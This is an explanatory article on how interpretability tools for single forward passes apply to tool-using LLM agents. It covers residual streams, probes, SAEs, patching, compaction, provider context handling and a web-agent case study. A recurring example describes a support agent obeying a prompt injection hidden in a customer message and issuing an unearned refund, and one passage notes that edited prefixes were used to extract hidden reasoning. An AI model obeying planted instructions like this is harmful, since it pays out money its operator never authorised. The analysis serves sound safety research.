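# Do interpretability methods for single forward passes extend to tool-using agents?

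## How does explaining an agent's run differ from explaining one forward pass?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces its outputs, using its inputs, its weights and the numbers it computes in between. For large language models, the networks behind chatbots, researchers built most of their tools around a single forward pass, in which the network takes a fixed piece of text and computes once to predict the next word or part of a word. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the past decade of explainable AI as mostly the interpretation of individual predictions.

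An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as querying a database, clicking through a website, running code or moving money, and that receives the result of each action before choosing the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, also called a scaffold, is ordinary code that builds the prompts, executes the tools the model requests, keeps the records, and calls the model again.

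Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and refund the full amount. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. A developer has the complete record of the run but still has to decide what would count as explaining it.

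### Forward pass, model call, run

The smallest level is the forward pass, one run of the network over its input. Its only output is a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the model's vocabulary, so a single pass cannot finish a sentence or take an action such as issuing a refund.

A model call consists of many forward passes. The software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a stop signal. Current models spend much of a call writing out reasoning, called chain of thought (CoT), before they commit to an answer or an action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) compares this text to activations, the numbers inside the network: "CoT is to a reasoning model as activations are to a forward pass." On this view, the written sentences are intermediate results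 of a longer computation, and researchers should study them as such. Experiments are needed to determine whether the written reasons cause the behaviour.

Macar and colleagues also list what makes this level harder to study. A call has serial depth, because each pass works on text that earlier passes produced. It is stochastic, so a second call on the same prompt can produce a different result. Its intermediate results are discrete words, but many interpretability tools depend on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one internal number changed slightly, and no gradient passes through the choice of a word. Finally, they list the unit of analysis as a question, and choose the sentence as theirs.

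A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the whole sequence of model calls, tool calls and results on one task. A step is one model call, the action the model chooses and the result that comes back. The model retains nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as a memoryless function from a prompt to an answer, so anything from the first step that the third depends on must be in the third step's prompt. If the model writes 250 tokens in each of the four calls in the refund run, the run contains about a thousand forward passes, and only a handful of them produce the refund command.

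### Inside a forward pass

The network first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model small enough that researchers still like to experiment on it, the list has 1,600 entries, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and there are 48 layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position, computes something, and adds the result back in. With r_ℓ for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ for what that layer computes:

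r_ℓ = r_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(r_{ℓ−1})

Each layer adds to the token's vector rather than replacing it, so the vector after the last layer is the original plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can separate its terms and work out which direction each one pushed the output.

F_ℓ has two parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). At each position, a head compares the vector there with those at every earlier position, gives each earlier position a weight, and copies over a weighted mix. F_ℓ therefore also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula omits. The MLP works on each position separately, so within a forward pass a sentence in the customer's message can affect the token predicted at the end of the prompt only through attention. Finally, the network multiplies the last vector by a matrix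 W_U to get one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

### The standard tools

A table in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of university course notes, sorts interpretability methods by the question each one answers and how fine-grained the answer is. Input attribution is used to find which input tokens mattered. The methods below examine the inside of the network, and their definitions come mostly from van Duijn and colleagues.

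The logit lens takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the network's final operation to it early, computing softmax(LN(r_ℓ)W_U), where LN is a rescaling. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. If "Paris" moves from hundredth place to first at one layer, that suggests the layer retrieved the fact. The predictions from early layers are often gibberish, so a later variant, the tuned lens, adds a small trained translation for each layer.

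A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labeled activations to test whether a property is readable at a given layer and position. They have to choose the labels in advance, a drawback that Bau Lab gives as a reason for turning to lenses. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses, which van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap.

The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of real cases the probe flags against the share of harmless cases it flags, as the alarm threshold loosens. The area equals the chance that the probe ranks a random real case above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC does not specify an alarm threshold, and if the bad action is rare, a probe with a good AUC can still produce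 mostly false alarms.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) answer a more open question: which concepts are active here, when nobody has drawn up a list? Single neurons are poor candidates for concepts, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard account is that the network packs in more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE is a second network that tries to unpack them. It takes an activation vector x, encodes it as a much longer list c of features with most entries at zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

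‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖c‖₁

which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty for having features active, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. When this works, a person can look at the texts that activate a feature and name it. Which features an SAE can find depends on the texts it saw in training.

Steering adds a direction v to a running model's activations r, giving r + αv, where α sets the strength, to test whether this changes the model's behaviour. The direction can come from several sources. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a trained probe, so steering tests whether a direction the probe found by correlation also has a causal effect. The test is imprecise because a large enough α changes many things at once.

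Activation patching is more surgical, and it needs two inputs. On the clean input, about the location of the Eiffel Tower, the model predicts "Paris". On the corrupted one, about the Colosseum, it predicts "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the corrupted input again with a single activation copied in from the clean run, and measures how much of "Paris" comes back:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

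Each P is the probability of "Paris" in that run. A value near 1 means that this component at this position carries enough information to restore the answer. The test is meant to find which component carries the difference between the two inputs, so it only makes sense if they differ in one known respect and otherwise match.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. A head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer uses that mark to find the B that followed the first A, and copies B as the prediction. Induction heads are relevant to agents because agents' prompts contain a lot of repeated text.

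In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw such wiring diagrams for individual prompts, tracing how a prompt led to one target token. They first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features, and then draw an attribution graph. The graph's nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the replacement gets wrong. Its edges show how much each node adds to the next. One prompt introduces a fictional National Digital Analytics Group and breaks off after the first letter of its acronym, and the model supplies "DAG". The graph for this prompt shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and each run through features for saying that word's first letter to the output.

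The method has two limitations. First, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt to keep the sums linear, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Second, the replacement model might reach the same answer as the original by a different mechanism. To check for this, the researchers perturb features in the original model and compare the response with what the graph predicts. The two generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

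### The loop in symbols

All of these tools live inside one forward pass, or inside several that a researcher compares. To see how much of a run that covers, it helps to write the run down. Let h_t be the history at step t: the system prompt, the descriptions of the tools, and the messages, actions and results so far, to the extent that the scaffold has kept them. The latest observation, o_t, is its newest entry. Let E_t be the state of the environment, such as the order database and the shop's bank account. Then each step goes like this:

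1. The model draws an action from its distribution given the history: a_t ~ π(· | h_t).
2. The environment changes in response: E_{t+1} = f_env(E_t, a_t).
3. The tool returns a new observation, o_{t+1}, which usually shows only a small part of E_{t+1}.
4. The scaffold updates the history: h_{t+1} = u(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).

Aghzal and colleagues use nearly the same symbols but write the action as a plain function of the history. Shah writes it as a random draw, which is closer to what happens. Shah also adds a score y between 0 and 1 for the whole run. A person has to define this score, for example as 1 if the shop paid out money it did not owe.

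In the refund run, o_1 is the customer's message with the buried instruction. The first action, a_1, is the order lookup, and o_2 is the order record. The second action, a_2, is text in which the model decides on a refund. This has no effect outside the model, so o_3 is empty. Then a_3 is the refund command, which moves the money, and a_4 is the confirmation. In many scaffolds, a single call would produce both the decision and the command.

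Where is the forward pass in all this? It is inside π. If an action consists of the tokens w_1 to w_n, its probability is a product:

π(a_t | h_t) = p(w_1 | h_t) × p(w_2 | h_t, w_1) × … × p(w_n | h_t, w_1, …, w_{n−1})

Each factor comes from one forward pass, so a single-pass method explains one factor of one action at one step. The functions u and f_env have no activations to probe.

### Why this token, and why this refund?

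Suppose the developer starts at the third call, where the damage is done, and picks the forward pass in which the model has written "issue_" and gives almost all of its probability to "refund". Every tool above can help explain why the model predicts this token. The logit lens would show the layer at which "refund" becomes the most likely token. Patching would find the positions that affect the prediction. An attribution graph would probably lead back to the list of tools, which contains the name of the refund command, and to the text of the second call, where the model had just settled on a refund. An induction head copying earlier text could account for much of the prediction. Even if all of this were correct, the developer would have learnt only that the agent issued a refund because it had written that it would.

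Shah calls it a category error to blame the refund command, which only carries out what the agent decided one step earlier. Blaming the confirmation is a worse mistake.

The question is better asked about the second call, one step earlier, which is where we would most want to look inside the model. A probe or an SAE feature might help show whether the model represented the buried sentence as an order from someone entitled to give one or as a customer's attempt to get away with something. But an explanation of the second call takes h_2 as given, and much of what the developer wants to know is about h_2. The developer wants to know whether the agent would have issued the refund without the buried sentence, what it would have done if the lookup had returned an order from three years ago, and whether this happens nine times in ten with such a message or once in fifty.

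Some of the causes are outside the model. The agent's refund tool has no approval step, and its scaffold pastes a stranger's words into the prompt. A payment system with a limit on refunds would have changed y without changing any activation up to the refund command. To explain why the refund was made, the developer needs to know the causes both inside and outside the model, and roughly how much each one mattered. Finding this out requires changing a possible cause and running the agent from that point many times, because the model's actions are sampled randomly.

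An agent's run consists of forward passes and some glue code, so explaining every pass would account for where the model's behaviour comes from. But explaining a thousand passes one by one has two problems as a way to explain the run. First, each explanation starts from an input that another explanation, or the outside world, has to account for, and the explanations together don't rank the passes by their effect on the outcome. Second, the explanations would be very large. Ameisen and colleagues report that an attribution graph can have millions of edges before pruning, even for a short prompt, and agents' prompts are rarely short.

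*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines trajectory attribution as identifying and ranking the earlier components of a run by how much they contributed to some behaviour. These components are pieces of the transcript (the written record of the run), such as user instructions, tool outputs and memory contents, whereas an attribution graph uses features. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) extends this task to actions that were not errors, which seems right. If an agent grants a refund that the shop's rules allow, the developer may well want to know whether it did so because of the rules or because the customer was insistent. The paper's proposed method first finds the steps that mattered and then the sentences within them.

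Not every agent failure requires explaining the whole run. The position paper *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, compares a standard interpretability puzzle with two failures of web agents. In the puzzle, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should supply "Mary". Swapping the names swaps the right answer, so the two versions are well suited to patching. In the first failure, an agent picks a sensible link but leaves out a closing bracket in the command. That is still a question about a token, and single-pass tools have a fair chance of answering it. In the second, the user wants a footballer's World Cup statistics from espn.com, but the agent searches Google, clicks on the player's name and lands on Wikipedia. Both actions are well-formed, so there is no malformed token from which to start the analysis.

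## Where is an agent's state kept between calls?

Because the model retains nothing between calls, an agent keeps almost all of its state outside the network. White-box methods read activations, so they can find only the part of that state included in a call's input.

### The places

Most of the state that reaches each call is in the context window, the tokens that the model receives as input. Aghzal and colleagues call this the agent's working memory, as opposed to the long-term memory in its weights and in outside stores. The same fact often appears in the context more than once. In half of the valid steps in their web-agent study, the agent had already used the value it needed in an earlier step, so it could recover the value from its action history even after the researchers scrambled the list of available actions.

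The server that runs the model also keeps a cache of attention keys and values. At each position, an attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give to that position, and a value, which is the content they copy. Because both are stored, the server doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token. Providers also reuse the cache across calls.

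Memory files remain after a run ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes notes for later sessions, such as build commands that work and mistakes to avoid. At the start of a session, the scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of these notes, whichever comes first. The rest stays on disk and has no effect on the model unless the agent opens the file.

A retrieval store is a database that the scaffold searches for passages relevant to the current step. Several agents may share one. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which a planner agent splits up the task, puts intermediate results in a shared memory, and has an executor agent make the tool calls. One agent's next action can then depend on what another agent wrote, or on information that exists only in that other agent's context window.

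Tool results go into the context window, but tools also keep state of their own, such as a logged-in browser session. The outside world keeps state too. For example, after an agent issues a refund, the shop has less money whether or not any later prompt mentions it.

Everything on this list except the cache reaches the network as input in the context window. For ordinary agents, the cache is not a hidden memory, even though it consists of numbers from inside the network, persists from one call to the next, and appears in no transcript. The reason for this also determines how much of a past run a researcher can reconstruct.

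### What one pass over the transcript recovers

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only, which means that an attention head can look at its own position and at earlier ones but never at later ones. Researchers call this restriction causal masking. Write r_ℓ(i) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. The formula for the residual stream, with the earlier positions now included, is

r_ℓ(i) = r_{ℓ−1}(i) + F_ℓ(r_{ℓ−1}(1), …, r_{ℓ−1}(i))

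Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on the token there and on the number i. If the vectors at positions 1 to i depend only on tokens 1 to i after layer ℓ−1, the same is true after layer ℓ, because the formula uses only those vectors and the weights. By induction, the vector at position i in every layer depends only on the weights and on tokens 1 to i.

If the text only grows during a run, each call receives everything the previous call received, followed by what that call wrote and the new tool result. The final transcript then begins with exactly the tokens that any earlier call processed, so the vectors at those positions are the same. One forward pass over the final transcript therefore reproduces the activations of every call, which took a thousand or so forward passes in the refund run.

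The match is exact in theory, but Shah notes that hosted servers can produce slightly different numbers from the same input, because rounding depends on the order of the additions and on how many requests the server handles together.

The server computed the cached keys and values from these same vectors, and it can compute them again from the text. Deleting the cache therefore loses no information, but recomputing it takes time.

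A model with no memory between calls still computes the same vectors whenever the opening text is the same, and attention heads in a later call can attend to them. When the third call issues the refund, the vectors at the buried instruction are the same as when the network first processed the customer's message, so a probe for injected instructions gives the same output at that position in every call.

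Those vectors also can't change in response to later information. If the order record shows that the order is three years old, the vectors at the customer's message stay the same. Only positions after the record can combine the message with the record, so a researcher who wants to know whether the agent changed its assessment has to look at those positions.

Later calls can use only part of what earlier calls computed. A head in layer ℓ reads the vectors that came out of layer ℓ−1. In a 48-layer network, later positions can therefore use what layer 40 computes at the buried instruction only from layer 41 upwards, and no head reads the output of layer 48. That output affects the rest of the run only through the token the software picks. The model has to write a result from its last layers as text before its first layers can use it.

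### How the prefix breaks

All of this depends on text only being added at the end. If two prompts share their first 5,000 tokens and then differ, their activations match at those 5,000 positions. After that they generally don't, even where the words are identical, because each activation also depends on the text before it. An edit near the top, where the system prompt and tool list are, therefore changes activations at the most positions.

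Scaffolds routinely make such edits. Common ones in Anthropic's developer guide *preserved thinking* include putting the current time in the system prompt and changing the tool list mid-session. If the first line of every prompt contains a new time, hardly any activations carry over from one call to the next. Some scaffolds also add a reminder after each batch of tool results and remove it before the next call, so that reminders don't pile up. Retrieval does no harm if the scaffold appends the passages and leaves them there, but replacing passages near the top for each call changes the activations for everything below them.

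Providers that offer prompt caching charge less for repeated text, but the server can reuse its work only up to the first change in the prompt. A cache hit is therefore good evidence that the cached part of the prompt stayed the same, while a miss is only weak evidence of a change because cache entries also expire.

If an agent switches to another model partway through a run, a final pass with the new model will still produce activations for the early calls, but they won't be the ones the old model computed. The new weights compute different vectors from the first token on, and a researcher can't simply reuse a probe or an SAE trained on the old model.

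### What the providers keep and drop

Whether a real agent's text only grows depends heavily on how the provider handles the reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* counts a whole loop of tool calls and results as one assistant turn, which ends when the model completes its answer. Within a turn, developers must send the reasoning back complete and unmodified with each tool result, so the model can build on it in the next call.

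Models differ in whether they keep earlier reasoning when the user writes again. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and the later models in those lines keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, as do the Fable and Mythos models. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. Under OpenAI's *conversation state* guide, developers send encrypted reasoning back with each request. On models that support it, a setting adds the reasoning from earlier turns to the next prompt.

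Suppose the customer writes back to complain that the refund was too small, and the agent runs on one of the older Claude models. The lookup command from the first turn is still in the prompt, but the reasoning before it has been removed, so the network now computes the activations at the command without that reasoning. A researcher who runs one pass over this later prompt and reads those activations isn't seeing the original computation, and nothing in the transcript shows the difference.

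Tool results can disappear too. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature in which the server replaces the oldest tool results with a placeholder once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It keeps the latest three results and the calls that produced the cleared ones. Developers can change these defaults. If the agent also has Anthropic's memory tool, it gets a warning shortly before the clearing and can save what it needs to a file.

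The server makes these edits after the request arrives, so the developer's own copy of the history stays complete. This is convenient for the developer but can mislead anyone who analyses the run later, because the log may contain an order record that the model no longer had when it issued the refund. The API's response includes the number of tool results and tokens removed, so a developer who keeps the responses can at least tell that the model did not have the full history.

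Anthropic has begun to enforce an append-only history on its newest models, for reasons unrelated to interpretability. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support article, explains that people trying to copy a model's abilities could edit the text before a block of encrypted reasoning and get Claude to print the reasoning. The API now checks that the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages still match the ones that produced the reasoning. If they don't, it returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the affected reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

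Passing this check doesn't quite guarantee the condition that the one-pass argument needs. As Anthropic explains, the check compares what the developer sent, not the server's edited copy, so a run can pass every check while the server clears half of the tool results. The check also gets in the way if a researcher wants to delete the buried instruction from the customer's message, keep the agent's later reasoning as it was, and see whether the refund still happens. On these models, the API will refuse the request or drop that reasoning.

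On Anthropic's own API, a conversation that switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses its earlier reasoning, although Fable 5.1 can read the earlier reasoning of Opus 5.5 after a switch the other way. A switch can happen unplanned in the middle of a run, for instance when a safety classifier refuses a request and the scaffold falls back to another model.

Outsiders never see the raw reasoning. They get a summary written by a different model, along with the full text in an encrypted block that only the provider can decode. On some of the newest models, the block works only for the account that created it and linked accounts. If an auditor replays a shared transcript from an unlinked account, the model runs without its earlier reasoning and no error appears.

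### Four calls and one compaction

Compaction replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary. *Compaction overview* describes two versions that run on Anthropic's servers. In one, the developer decides when to compact, and in the other, the API compacts once the prompt reaches a set size. Developers can also write their own summarizer. In an example in Anthropic's documentation, compaction reduces a history of more than fifty exchanges from nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand.

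The refund run is much too short to need compaction, but it can show how compaction works. Suppose the system prompt and tool list take up 1,000 tokens, the customer's message 200 and the order record 200, and the model writes 250 tokens per call. After the second call, the transcript has 1,900 tokens. The scaffold then compacts everything after the tool list into 150 tokens, roughly "The customer wants a refund. The order exists. The decision is to refund the full amount. The next step is to issue the refund."

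| Call | In the text | In the activations | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: looks up the order | System prompt, tool list and customer's message (1,200 tokens) | New vectors at every position | Nothing |
| 2: decides to refund | The same, plus call 1's reasoning and command, and the order record (1,650 tokens) | Call 1's vectors, unchanged, plus new ones for the order record | Nothing |
| 3: issues the refund | System prompt, tool list and summary (1,150 tokens) | The old vectors for the first 1,000 tokens, plus new ones for the summary | The customer's exact words, the order record, the reasoning of calls 1 and 2, and every vector at those positions |
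| 4: confirms | Call 3's prompt, plus the refund command and a 30-token result (1,430 tokens) | Call 3's vectors, unchanged, plus new ones for the result | Nothing further |

The table leaves out a fifth model call, the one that writes the summary. In the version that runs in the developer's own code, the scaffold appends a summary request to the old history and calls the model again. This is the last call in which any attention head can attend to the buried instruction. A developer who wants to know how a stranger's instruction became a decision to refund the full amount should examine the second call and this one. By the third call, the prompt states the decision without showing where it came from, and a probe for injected instructions has only a reasonable-sounding summary to work with.

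The model also processes the words of the summary twice, with different activations. When it writes them, the activations at those positions can draw on the customer's message and the order record, and may contain much that the words don't. When the model reads them in the third call, it computes the activations again from only the system prompt, the tool list and the summary, so any information that was in the earlier activations but not in the words is lost.

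To recompute the whole run, a researcher now needs two passes, one over the old history up to the end of the summary and one over the text that starts with the summary. Each further compaction of this kind adds a pass. This assumes that the same model wrote the summary, but Anthropic's tool lets developers use a cheaper model for that step. The first pass would then have to stop before the summary request, and the summary call would need its own pass with the cheaper model's weights.

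Some versions of compaction keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only what came before. The vectors at the kept words still change, because those words now follow a summary instead of the original text. If Anthropic's software triggers compaction while a tool call is waiting for its result, it removes that call from the history before the model writes the summary. Anthropic expects the model to issue the call again if it still needs to.

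An agent can evidently do good work without its old activations. Anthropic says that it trains its models on long tasks with simple compaction, and that for most workloads this works about as well as more elaborate schemes. Elsewhere it advises against compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details. Explaining an agent's run often depends on those details.

People can read the summary in Anthropic's client-side version. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and is not intended for people to interpret. A developer can see that compaction took place but not whether the buried instruction survived it. Automatic compaction preserves tools that the developer added during the conversation, but if the developer triggers compaction by hand, the item leaves those tools out and the developer has to supply them again.

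Scaffolds that run outside the provider's API can keep better records. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, compacts only the model's input and keeps every message in the core history. This preserves the early details, but a researcher still has to work out which of them were in the input at a given call.

### Agents that exchange vectors

The agents discussed so far pass on their state by putting it in the recipient's context window, usually as text. Some experimental multi-agent systems instead pass hidden states or attention caches directly from one model to another, so the sender doesn't have to express its results in words.

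The derivation above fails for the receiving model. Its vectors depend on vectors from the sender as well as on its own tokens, so a pass over its own transcript won't reproduce them, and its cache is a hidden memory. A researcher can recompute what the sender sent if they have its full text, its weights and the software that passes the vectors along, and if the sender's history has only been added to. Otherwise, someone has to save the vectors during the run. Systems like this are still the exception, but in them the transcript would no longer be a complete record of what the agents told each other.

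### What to save

Activations can be preserved in little space by saving the tokens that produced them and rerunning the model. In the largest GPT-2, the vectors at one position contain 76,800 numbers across the 48 layers. At two bytes per number, the vectors for a run of 100,000 tokens (far more than GPT-2 could read) would take up about 15 gigabytes. The tokens would fit in 200 kilobytes.

Shah borrows the software debugging practice of recording every nondeterministic input and rerunning the rest. Shah counts the full message history as part of the exact state at a step. This is slightly too loose for white-box work, because the history a scaffold stores can differ from the prompt that reached the network in the ways described above. Only the provider can make a complete record for a hosted model with hidden reasoning.

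Nobody needs to save the cache, or the random seed if the tokens that the model wrote are on record. Running the agent forward from a past step is more demanding, since that also requires the state of the tools, the files and the outside world. To recompute the activations of a past call, one needs:

- The exact sequence of tokens that the network received, after any retrieval, clearing and compaction. It is safer to store the token numbers than the text, since the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. The sequence includes things the developer never typed, such as the reasoning settings that Anthropic's API writes into the prompt.
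- The tokens that the model wrote in that call, including hidden reasoning.
- The contents of any image or document in the prompt. A link to the latest screenshot may lead to a different picture tomorrow.
- The exact weights, with any fine-tuning, and the numerical precision and serving software if small differences matter.
- Anything that changed the activations directly, such as a steering vector with its layer and strength, or a cache from another agent.
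- The same record for every helper call that wrote a summary or a memory note, including which model wrote it.

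## Which assumptions of single-pass methods fail in a web agent?

A researcher who has saved all of this can recompute the activations of any call and apply the standard tools to them. But researchers developed those tools on short, controlled puzzles, and they rely on assumptions that hold there but may not hold in an agent's run. Aghzal and colleagues named these assumptions in a position paper and tested most of them on a web agent in a longer case study.

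### Five assumptions

Localizability is the assumption that a small set of components and positions within one step consistently accounts for a behaviour across examples. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", so changing "keys" to "key" makes "is" the right verb. The researcher knows in advance which word matters and can look for the attention heads that carry its number to the verb. A web agent's prompt contains a task, a page, a list of possible actions and a history, and usually nobody knows in advance which part to change.

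Stationarity means that the inputs stay comparable, which gives activation patching a fixed baseline. After each action, the agent's context changes, and the website may change too. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that no two steps share a comparable baseline. That seems right, but patching only needs two versions of the same step, and the hard part is making the second version.

Temporal locality is the assumption that a decision is encoded at the moment it appears in the output. But an agent may commit to a plan gradually, so that its activations don't cleanly represent the commitment at any single point. A bad decision can also precede the visible failure by several steps, a longer gap than the one between deciding on the refund and issuing it.

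Probes, SAEs and steering vectors also become less reliable as the activations they are applied to differ more from those used to build them. An SAE trained on ordinary text may lack features for tracking a goal over many steps or choosing between tools.

The position paper adds a closed-system assumption, that everything relevant happens inside the model. This fails in a web agent, which can perform identical computations before and after a site goes down for maintenance and get different outcomes. The case study leaves this assumption out, but an experiment is hardly necessary, since the environment's next state depends on its current state as well as on the agent's action. The failure matters for explaining why a run ended badly, but not for explaining why the model chose a given action from a given prompt, because everything relevant to that choice happens inside the model.

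### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

Aghzal and colleagues sort agent failures by how far these assumptions still hold. In a surface-level failure, the model generates the wrong text, such as a malformed argument, a wrong fact, or a command with a syntax error. The missing bracket from the first section is an example. The error is visible in the output, and earlier work has traced several such errors to particular mechanisms.

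In a trajectory-level failure, the output may be well-formed, but the model chose the wrong action, as when the agent went to Wikipedia instead of ESPN. The failure can be one bad decision, such as misjudging whether an action is possible on the current page. It can also build up over many steps, as when an agent drifts from its goal or keeps trying something that plainly doesn't work.

They also distinguish agents from models that only produce text. The tools have worked best on factual recall, a surface-level task without an agent. For surface-level failures of agents, they expect that localizability may still hold, while the stationarity and closed-system assumptions weaken. The assumptions all hold for reasoning failures without an agent, but in their view trajectory-level failures of agents violate all of them.

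The paper describes the distinction between surface-level and trajectory-level failures as not strictly binary, and its own test case shows why. It studies agents that try to use page elements that don't exist, and it presents this as a trajectory-level failure because the agent seems to pursue a strategy that doesn't fit the website. But the error is visible in the output, and a scaffold could catch every instance with a line or two of code that compares the chosen action with the list of available ones. By the paper's own description, this is arguably a surface-level failure. If single-pass tools struggle even with this error, they are less likely to work on goal drift, which the study did not test.

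### The agent and its invented buttons

The agent in the case study runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 28 layers. It performs tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark on live websites, with at most ten interactions per task. At each interaction, the scaffold gives the model the task, up to three earlier steps with a verdict on each, a simplified version of the page, and a list of available actions. The model must write a one-sentence thought and then copy an action from the list. The prompt includes an instruction in capital letters not to take any other action.

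Aghzal and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it isn't on the list. Of the 2,071 actions they collected across 300 episodes, 32.6% (about 675) were hallucinated.

In one episode, the task is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax. The model tries to type into a search box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the page has no such box. Clicking on "Shop" would have been a valid first move. Many of the errors are similar. When the logit lens is applied where the model names the element, the predictions in hallucinated cases settle on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore" in layers 21 to 27. At layer 24, the top prediction is often the Chinese word for "search", before it changes to the English one. In valid cases, the predictions in the same layers settle on words that are on the page. The model seems to have a general idea of what to do on a website but doesn't check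 it against the site it is using.

The experiments use three positions in the text. The first is the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The other two are in the action. One is the start of the selector, the expression that identifies a page element, and the other is the start of the selector value, the text within that expression that names the element.

### Which components are responsible?

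To test localizability, the researchers disturbed one component at a time at the start of the selector value in valid actions. They either multiplied an MLP's output by ten or added random noise to an attention head, then measured how much the correct token's probability fell. Disturbing most components had little effect.

Some of the amplified MLPs did produce invalid actions, but of a different kind. One turned a valid element name into "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros, which does not resemble a plan to search the site. Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that no individual component contributes much to natural hallucinations. This is weak evidence, because multiplying a layer's output by ten gives the later layers an input unlike anything from training. A component could be important to the decision and still produce gibberish when amplified.

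The joint interventions are a better test than changing one component at a time. Earlier research had reduced hallucinations by amplifying attention heads and weakening certain MLPs, on the theory that what the model remembered was overriding what it had just read. Of the dozens of such combinations tried on the web agent, the best tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Using the ten heads that had mattered most in the one-at-a-time test fixed only 4.4% and broke 3.5%. Amplifying the heads of layers 22 and 27 together fixed 5.9% but broke 27.6%.

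Nobody has found a small set of components that controls this failure. However, the search only scaled components by a constant at the start of the selector value, so it would miss any component that matters earlier, while the model is still writing its thought.

### Which part of the input is responsible?

To study the input side, the researchers took the cases in which the model began the element's name with "Search" and added noise to one part of the text at a time. The probability of "Search" averaged 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.68 with noise at the start of the selector, but fell to 0.33 with noise on the action list. The researchers then restored clean activations, one layer and position at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. The best restoration recovered 0.36 after noise on the action list, and less than 0.02 after either of the other two kinds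 of noise.

The 0.36 recovery does little to locate the computation, because it comes from restoring the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer (counting from zero). By then the vector at the predicting position is nearly the finished prediction, so restoring it mostly puts the answer back. Consistent with this, 0.33 plus 0.36 is 0.69, about the level under the other two kinds of noise. Restoring the attention output in one layer recovers at most 0.075, and restoring the MLP output in one layer recovers at most 0.067. The drop from noise on the list is the more informative result.

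Even the drop is hard to act on. In the Eiffel Tower example, knowing that the landmark's name matters suggests what to change. Here the noise affects the element names, the punctuation and the order of the entries all at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these led the model to a search box that doesn't exist.

The part of the input that matters also differs between examples. Adding noise to the list could change the decision only in the half of valid steps where the agent couldn't recover its choice from its history. A researcher who corrupts only the list would conclude that it is irrelevant in many cases where the agent's history also contained the information it needed.

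That is a real obstacle, and agents run into it constantly because their prompts repeat their own past actions. It also has a known remedy, which is to corrupt both copies together. (Reusing the same value in half of all valid steps also suggests that this agent often went back to an element it had already tried, so a better agent might have fewer backups of this kind.)

### Can one build a matched pair?

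The recorded steps don't provide matched pairs of valid and hallucinated actions for patching because they come from different sites, tasks and histories. The researchers tried to create such pairs by taking runs whose first action was valid, deleting that action from the list, and running the agent again.

This produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the model picked another valid action. The original and altered runs also diverged quickly. One step later, they chose the same element 28.1% of the time, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means the same set of words.

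Aghzal and colleagues describe this as cascading divergence, and it is a serious problem for comparing later steps. But the overlap between pages rises to 0.63 at the next step and 0.67 at the one after, so the runs partly reconverge. Two runs on live websites might also diverge with no deletion at all, so we would need a control without deletions to tell how much of the divergence the deletion caused.

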